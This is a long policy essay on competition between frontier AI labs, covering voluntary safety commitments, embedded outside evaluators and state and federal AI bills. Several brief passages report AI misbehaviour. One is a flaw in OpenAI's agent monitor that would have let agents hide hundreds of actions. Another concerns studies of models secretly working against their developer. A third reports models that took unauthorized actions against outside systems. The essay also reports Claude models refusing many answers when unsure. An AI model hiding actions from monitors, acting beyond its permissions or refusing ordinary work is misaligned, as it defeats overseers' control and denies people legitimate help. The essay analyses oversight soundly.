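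That is good evidence of what Hassabis hoped, but weaker evidence of what he would have done. Mallaby began his research in late 2022, when DeepMind was losing its lead, which gave Hassabis a reason to remember his plans for that lead favorably. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* has a similar reservation about Mallaby's claim that Hassabis wished to slow down after ChatGPT but "saw no choice but to rush forward", calling the explanation plausible, "if perhaps also conveniently" so. The emails show that OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google, but they don't mention a plan by Hassabis to slow down near the end.

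DeepMind's lead was also less secure than the story requires. In 2012 it dropped out early from the bidding to hire the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, and Google outbid the Chinese company Baidu at $44 million. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, a separate team inside Google, had about 100,000 graphics processors and Facebook's lab 15,000 to 20,000, while DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Brain for its Go-playing program. These were an outsider's guesses, but they suggest that DeepMind depended on another team in its own company for computing power. According to the *Book review*, around 2019 DeepMind also underestimated how much AI would improve just from using more computing power.

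So OpenAI probably shortened a lead that other companies would have reduced more slowly. The case against OpenAI is stronger for its release of ChatGPT in 2022 than for its founding in 2015. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer doubts this and points out that hostile countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons.

A single leading lab might have been safer because it would have had more time to work on safety. A lab that is 12 months ahead can spend almost a year on safety at the end and still finish first, but if a rival is three months behind, it has only those three months. In the race model by Armstrong and his colleagues, disaster is also less likely when there are fewer teams.

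But nobody could have forced the lab to use that time for safety. Google had refused to let an outside board overrule it, even though DeepMind's founders had made such a board a condition of the sale. The other condition has eroded too. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and Fortune (2026) described a public fight between Google DeepMind and its own staff over defence contracts. The plan also depended on Hassabis staying in charge. After a reshuffle in August 2026, some employees wondered whether his new role as chairman would lead to him leaving the company.

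Hassabis might not have slowed down either. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission, though Mallaby considers this normal for a successful founder.

Whether a single lab would have been safer depends on which danger one fears most. It would have reduced the risk of an accident caused by haste, if its leaders were careful. But it would have increased the risk that one person or company would control AGI, which was what worried Musk, Sutskever and Brockman. Creating OpenAI as a rival did little to reduce that risk, because its founders soon had the same argument about who would control it.

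### Where the labs have cooperated

Distrust between the labs' leaders, including Musk's worries about DeepMind, did not stop safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind from working together. In June 2017 a group that included Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Legg of DeepMind published a method for training AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour. Labs later used versions of it to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful.

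In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published what they found. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as, or better than, its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that, when unsure, Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

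A single leading lab would have had no rival to check it in this way, which is a point in favour of having several. But the exercise was limited, because the labs tested models that were already on sale and learned nothing about what their rival was training or how fast. That same August, news broke that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use. Anthropic kept access open for safety tests. Trust over safety testing survived the commercial dispute, perhaps because both companies had clearly defined what the testing covered.

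The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. That July, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta joined a public appeal to preserve people's ability to read much of current models' reasoning, which is useful for safety.

By 2026 lab leaders were supporting each other's proposals. Hassabis briefed the heads of the other labs before he published his plan for a standards body, and told Axios that they agreed with it at a high level. On 6 September OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Six days later Amodei called for pacing, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him, even though Musk had spent part of that spring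 in court trying to have Altman removed from OpenAI.

These endorsements show that the leaders' goals overlap, but they are weak evidence of trust, because a leader gives up nothing by agreeing that everyone should slow down. The earlier cooperation also required little sacrifice, since sharing a safety technique or a list of vulnerabilities helps every lab and holds none of them back. Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had done, is better evidence, since others can see whether he keeps it. No lab in these examples gave up a lead because it trusted another to do the same.

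### What a law could repair

Law is best at repairing distrust about whether promises will be kept. DeepMind's founders sold the company on a condition they couldn't enforce, Musk's partners couldn't get him to sign a contract, and OpenAI wrote its own test for when to stop competing. A statute could turn promises like these into legal duties, with a penalty for breaking them and an official who can demand the developers' records.

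Lawsuits are a poor substitute for a regulator. Musk and his co-founders fell out in 2017, he sued in 2024, and in 2026 the court dismissed the case without deciding who had broken their word. A regulator wouldn't have to wait for a former partner with a grievance and enough money to sue. But a legal duty has to be specific. A regulator could check whether a lab had waited 60 days before using a new model for AI research, but a
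 duty to "stop competing with a value-aligned project" would be almost impossible to enforce.

Compulsory tests and inspections could partly reduce labs' distrust of one another's competence by showing how carefully each one works, and a minimum standard would remove the worst fears about the least careful. Reliable information might also prevent panics like the one that Mallaby says led to ChatGPT. But no law can make a lab better at safety than the science allows. If inspectors can't tell whether a very capable model is safe, an honest report will leave the developer's rivals as worried as before. And a lab convinced that only it can do the job won't change its mind because a rival gets a good report.

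Distrust of motives is the hardest kind to cure by law. No statute could have made Musk trust Hassabis to use AGI well, or made Sutskever and Brockman trust Musk to. But a law could limit what the winner can do with its power, as they tried to do by contract. For example, it could require a board that the chief executive can't replace, or let a public authority stop a company from using a model internally. Rivals would then have less reason to race because they would have less to fear from losing.

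Such a law would also give the government some of the power, and the labs would have to trust whoever runs it. Brockman had expected the question to come up. In July 2017 he sent Musk a three-step path for OpenAI, from nonprofit to for-profit company to "Government project". He put dates beside the first two steps and wrote "when: ??" beside the third.

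## Whether voluntary commitments have held under competition

Since 2023 the labs have made enough public promises, not backed by any AI law, for outsiders to check how well they keep them. The leading labs did much of what they had promised when it was cheap or good for business, and did worst on promises that were expensive and hard to observe. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, regardless of what its rivals did, if its safeguards weren't ready.

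### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The promises included testing models for dangers before release, partly with independent experts, sharing information about risks with governments and each other, and protecting the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief could use them to run a copy. The White House called the promises "an important bridge to government action", but it set up no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

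In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the companies' compliance themselves. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

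The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

The companies' lowest average score, 17%, was for protecting model weights. (The paper also reports 22.9%, but its individual company scores average 17%.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and none got full marks. The second-lowest average, 34%, was for encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half the companies got full marks automatically because they made no models that produce either.

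A company could score low without breaking its word, because the companies had never promised to publish most of this information, and labs have good reasons to keep security details secret. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

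The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs competing hardest at the frontier, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. This suggests that competition doesn't simply make companies break their promises. But commercial incentives do seem to have influenced which promises they kept. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also advertising, whereas customers can't see good security. None of the eight promises required a company to hold back a model that failed its tests, so the scores don't measure whether a lab would do that while a rival was catching up.

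### The Seoul promises of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the companies each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below them. By the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they were to publish safety frameworks explaining these commitments. Twenty companies eventually signed, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

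In a list dated 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit, METR named eight companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. So at least eight of the 20 signatories appear to have met the deadline. In November 2025, eight of the 20 still had no framework, including all three Chinese signatories. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than half of which were announced in 2025. Most of these companies therefore waited until the deadline was weeks away or had passed.

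The companies that missed this deadline by nine months more likely did so because they faced no consequences than because of competition or vague wording. Publishing a document takes few resources and doesn't slow a lab down, and the promise specified a date.

Vague wording is a bigger problem inside the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria that draw on industries with decades of experience managing risk, such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural for such a young field. But they found the commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommended that outsiders check whether companies follow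 their own frameworks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews.

### When a rival is less careful

The Seoul promise made no exception for competition, but OpenAI later wrote one into its own framework. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its own. It must also judge that doing so won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

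The conditions about risk and relative strength are weaker than they look. If a rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be more careful than the rival. If the rival's release created a 5% chance of catastrophe and four other labs each added half a percentage point by relaxing their safeguards, each could call its own contribution small, but the total risk would rise to about 7%. The requirement to announce the change publicly is more useful, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the exception.

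Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was stricter. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The promise applied whether or not other labs did the same. However, Anthropic could always revise the policy, and warned in the document that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

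On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic thinks any developer with such a system should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. For itself, it promises ambitious research projects on security, monitoring of all its critical development work, and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". In return, Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three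 to six months, which gives the public more information than before.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which a careful lab that paused alone would leave the least careful ones to set the pace. Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". So it gave up the promise before it faced that choice, because it expected competition to make the promise too hard to keep.

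An appendix preserves part of the old promise. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. It also promises to follow the industry-wide measures when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. This is how a player in an assurance game would behave. It makes Anthropic's caution depend on what it can find out about its rivals, so Anthropic has good reason to want inspections and laws that cover them.

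OpenAI can use its exception only after a rival has released a dangerous system, and it must announce that it is doing so. Anthropic doesn't have to wait for such a release, because it never promised to follow the industry-wide measures on its own. On this point, Anthropic's current policy is looser than OpenAI's 2025 framework, although Anthropic's original policy was much tighter.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the revision broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions, and called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The warning in the old policy is a partial defence, since anyone who read it closely knew that the promise could change. But the value of a promise to pause whatever rivals do lies in its holding when rivals don't pause. Anthropic kept the right to change the policy and then used it for exactly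 that reason.

Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework to comply with California's SB 53. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that this framework is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on models used only internally. Amodei defended both the separate framework and the revised policy as necessary for flexibility.

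### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

In July 2026 Anthropic revised the policy again, rewriting its threshold for automated AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning that capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and further acceleration is likely to follow.

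METR's November estimate of a doubling, mostly due to AI, seemed to fit this definition. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have already been crossed, thezvi reported. But the estimate was uncertain enough that a sceptic could disagree. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

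Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to pause if it reached a new capability level without adequate safeguards. Under the current policy, Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold. If it has, it must carry out the security projects and monitoring and produce an externally reviewed report, but it doesn't have to pause unless the appendix on its lead over competitors applies.

METR's finding also embarrassed Anthropic because it came two months after Amodei called in an essay for the industry to slow down. The finding is weak evidence that he was insincere, since most of the acceleration METR measured happened before the essay. Measuring the rate again after a year of pacing would be a better test.

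### What embedded evaluators can see

The dispute over the threshold shows why outsiders need to see more than a lab's published reports. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to its employees'. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

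METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR can then tell readers what kind it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

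Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought that Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors weakened its case. Large banks get teams of examiners, who rotate between postings and follow methods developed over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Embedded evaluators also lack a bank supervisor's legal powers. If they find that a lab has broken a promise, they can publish the finding but can't fine the lab, halt a training run or make it fix a fault.

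Evaluators also differ in their financial ties to the labs. METR accepts no payment from the labs it assesses, though they give it free use of their models. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, is a business partner, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. The $1 billion that critics mention is what each of the two expects to invest in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but Anthropic does pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should do this work for a lab while having other significant business with it.

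OpenAI started with a small trial in which the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The trial ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, and OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards it actually uses, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. The evaluators weren't free to disclose what it had removed.

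On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. In a later post, thezvi thought Anthropic hadn't fully delivered such access either, because both labs have intellectual property to protect.

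The labs' distrust of each other helps explain these limits. CNA noted that companies fear evaluators could take their secrets to a rival, and METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR also disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Government evaluators would face the same problem, but a law could punish leaks and require every lab to give the same access.

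### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews show what outside scrutiny can add. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering the previous six months, in which it raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In a review published on 20 October, METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If METR is right, the main reason to think the risk is low will weaken as the models improve.

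METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In May, METR had judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim, made in an earlier report, that the risk from automated research was very low.

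These criticisms are evidence that METR is willing to embarrass a lab that gives it access, and Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting the reviews. But Anthropic can carry on as before after a bad review, and redactions still limit what METR can publish. They kept METR's more detailed estimates out of the November report on the speed of Anthropic's research.

The August risk report also disclosed a failure that Anthropic had missed. Its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is. In response, Anthropic revised upward its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. This looks like incompetence, since a company that meant to cheat would hardly have published the gap. An evaluator with access to the classifiers might have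 found it sooner.

### What restraint has cost

Labs have sometimes held back when no rule required it. Anthropic made its largest known sacrifice of this kind with models of the Mythos class, which it had in February 2026 but didn't make generally available until June. Until then, it offered them only to selected partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses in their software. In a reply to Calvin that thezvi reproduced, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He gave no figure for lost revenue.

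Amodei also said that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that they block legitimate biologists, and that competitors use this to win customers. This sacrifice is smaller than the delay but continuing, and it is better evidence because any biologist can compare the models, while nobody outside the company knew the delay's original date. It also suggests that the race to the top has limits, because rivals are advertising their lower standard on this safeguard.

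Late in the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work after their models had attacked outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused some training and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old work. OpenAI didn't quantify how far its own pause set it back against competitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that slowing down was a good first step, but that frontier AI needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

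Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining, which Amodei announced on 30 November, is harder to assess. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or could tell when pretraining really began. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to proceed. The company kept releasing products during the autumn, including Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

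The same post gave some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The disclosure deserves more weight than an essay because a false statement in such a document can lead to lawsuits.

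The delay's effect on Anthropic's business is unknown. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning after the essay, but a major share index was adding the company that day and index funds had to buy the stock, so the rise is weak evidence that investors weren't worried about the delay. Any harm will appear in 2027, when Anthropic's next model arrives later than it otherwise would have and customers can compare it with rivals' models.

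### Bad faith, pressure or vague wording?

The right remedy for a broken commitment depends on why the company broke it. Clearer wording would help if the company misunderstood the commitment, but not if it never meant to keep it.

Vague wording should lead honest readers to disagree about whether a company has complied, and this happened with the White House promises. The two scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues initially disagreed on 117 of their 480 judgements, about a quarter, and the team named the wording as a core source of disagreement. Vagueness and the lack of monitoring probably explain much of the poor record on those promises, but they don't explain the missing Seoul frameworks, because anyone can tell whether a company has published one.

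Competitive pressure should make labs most likely to break promises that would cause them to lose their position, especially when a rival is close. The change to Anthropic's policy fits this well, and the company gave competition as its reason. But a lab that simply no longer wanted to keep a burdensome promise could give the same reason. Internal documents from the months before February 2026 might show whether competition drove the change, if they recorded which safeguards Anthropic expected to miss and how far behind it thought it would fall.

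Bad faith is the hardest cause to establish, because it depends on what executives intended when they made the promise. Studies of published documents can't detect it, so the evidence has to come from private messages, whistleblowers or sworn testimony, like the 2016 email in which Sutskever told his co-founders that OpenAI could stop sharing its science later. No evidence that direct supports a charge of bad faith over the White House promises or Anthropic's revision, though the published record can't rule it out.

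Anthropic's appendix offers a future test of its claim that competition has kept it from following its own industry-wide recommendations. If a law or reliable inspections showed that the other leading labs were following them, the company would lose its stated reason for not doing so. If it then followed them, that would support its claim, but its critics would have a much stronger case if it found another reason not to.

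## Whether the labs have backed actual bills

A lab risks little by asking for regulation in general. Once lawmakers are considering a specific bill, the lab has to decide whether to endorse it, ask for changes, oppose it, or stay quiet and leave the fight to trade associations and donors.

### Altman before the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability. The agency would enforce safety standards and could take a licence away, and independent experts would audit the labs. He suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

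Eight days later, in London, he said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, which EU legislators were then debating. He withdrew the threat within days. In June, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the Act. The high-risk label in the Act would have brought heavy legal obligations, and in September 2022 the company had told officials that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, even though people could use it for risky purposes.

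OpenAI wrote that paper eight months before the testimony, and a company can want licences for much stronger models and light rules for GPT-3 without contradicting itself. The contrast is still awkward, because OpenAI offered to accept a licence in the United States when no licensing bill was close to passing there, but resisted duties that European legislators were close to imposing.

On 8 May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He didn't renew his 2023 proposal to license developers, though licensing a developer is not quite the same as approving each of its models. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield labs from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

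OpenAI changed direction again in September 2026, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). His reason was that AI was speeding up its own development. That fits the 2026 change but not the one before it, since models also became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, when OpenAI moved the other way. Politics explains the 2025 position better, because Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted light regulation. In 2026, however, OpenAI moved towards compulsory rules while Trump was still rejecting them, though by then the public supported regulation.

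### California's two bills

SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener, was the first American bill to put serious safety duties on frontier labs. According to *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*, the bill would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over safety incidents.

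OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August 2024. It warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and said that Congress should regulate frontier AI. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise any provision of his bill. Google and Meta also sent critical letters.

In July 2024 Anthropic, the lab that talked most about catastrophe, made its support for California's SB 1047 conditional on amendments. It wanted the state to hold labs responsible for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing detailed rules beforehand. Legislators made some concessions, replacing possible criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowing the attorney general's powers, according to *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. Dario Amodei then stopped short of endorsing the bill, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that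 its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

Elon Musk was the only head of a major lab to support the bill outright. He called it a "tough call" but thought California should probably pass it, even though it would have covered xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs also urged Newsom to sign. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

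Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure, and Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, before the legislature's final vote. Anthropic said it would prefer a federal law but that powerful AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington reached agreement.

OpenAI looked for a way around the state's rules. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom, Lehane (2025) proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code, and it had also committed to federal testing. It would therefore have been compliant at once, without making any new commitments. Meta had refused to sign the code, so it would have needed a federal agreement.

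According to the letter, states can't match federal agencies' national security expertise or access to sensitive information. That is a good reason not to have California test models, but SB 53 doesn't require the state to do so.

*Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) described the signing of SB 53 as the end of a lobbying battle with companies including OpenAI and Meta. The final text lets California accept some federal rules in place of its own incident reporting, and OpenAI welcomed this as a step towards harmonised rules. A year later, Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". OpenAI can say that it didn't formally oppose the bill, since the 2025 letter never mentions it by name, but it would be more accurate to say that OpenAI accepted the bill once it had passed.

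### New York and Illinois

New York's legislators had included a provision for outside audits in the RAISE Act. It was dropped during months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, before she completed the final version in March 2026.

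Illinois then required the audits that New York had dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 while it was before the legislature, Capitol News Illinois reported. TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected in committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgements without national standards. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald.

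The two labs' support counts for more here than in New York, because the Illinois law requires more of them and they backed it before the vote. They also had some influence on the text. My Rewind 93.5 reported that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others by clarifying who could be an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect trade secrets. Legislators also delayed the audits until 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. Auditors will judge each lab only against the framework that lab wrote.

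Labs and their critics disagree more sharply about liability than about audits. OpenAI had earlier supported a different Illinois bill, under which labs could have escaped liability for catastrophic harm caused by their models. That is compatible with its position on audits, since an audit has a predictable cost and a lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt a lab. The two positions do suggest that OpenAI fears liability laws more than audit requirements.

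OpenAI's next endorsements came on 9 September 2026, when it backed four California bills, including SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on auditors. All four had already passed the legislature, so its support could influence only whether Governor Newsom signed them. By the next day he had signed two bills on audits and assessments, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

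Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four before, and said it had changed its position because of the recent jump in capabilities. As recently as July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) had warned states against "mission creep" and wanted them to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. In September he still preferred federal assessments, but thought California could set the rules until Congress acted.

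### Overriding the states

The labs disagreed most clearly over preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass it. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

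Trump tried to bypass Congress in December with an executive order. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous", Broadband Breakfast reported. Companies and their associations also opposed laws in individual states. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

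xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. The state replaced the law before any court had ruled, and a privacy group complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuit complicates Musk's record, but the Colorado law dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems, so he could sincerely oppose it and still want rules to prevent catastrophes.

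OpenAI's policy is "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until Congress can adopt them as a national standard. Lehane argued in July that conflicting laws would take staff away from safety work, especially at start-ups and small companies. The point about small companies is weak for the laws he was praising. SB 53, for example, puts its main duties only on large developers.

Anthropic would accept only a federal law at least as strong as its June framework. It also wanted any override of state laws to be "surgical", so that states could still regulate child safety and consumer protection.

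### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan combined these positions by pairing outside audits with limits on the states. The July version would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that this ban had no end date and that the bill left the first decision about releasing a dangerous model to its developer. TechNet responded to the bill by praising the broader draft that came before it.

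On 15 September, at a round table with members of Congress, Lehane said OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including its independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work. OpenAI did not endorse the whole bill. The bill would also limit state laws, as OpenAI had wanted since early 2025.

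Trahan has since separated the two. Her November outline would let stricter state laws survive, which is known as a federal floor. Lau and colleagues noted that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said at a debate on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". A federal floor wouldn't provide one, because states could still set stricter rules.

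By its own test, Anthropic should reject the July version's limits on the states. The bill's threshold for computing power is ten times as high as the one in Anthropic's framework, so the bill is weaker than the framework, at least in coverage.

### The money

In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were among the largest donors too. NOTUS reported that other early donors included the investor Ron Conway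 and the AI company Perplexity.

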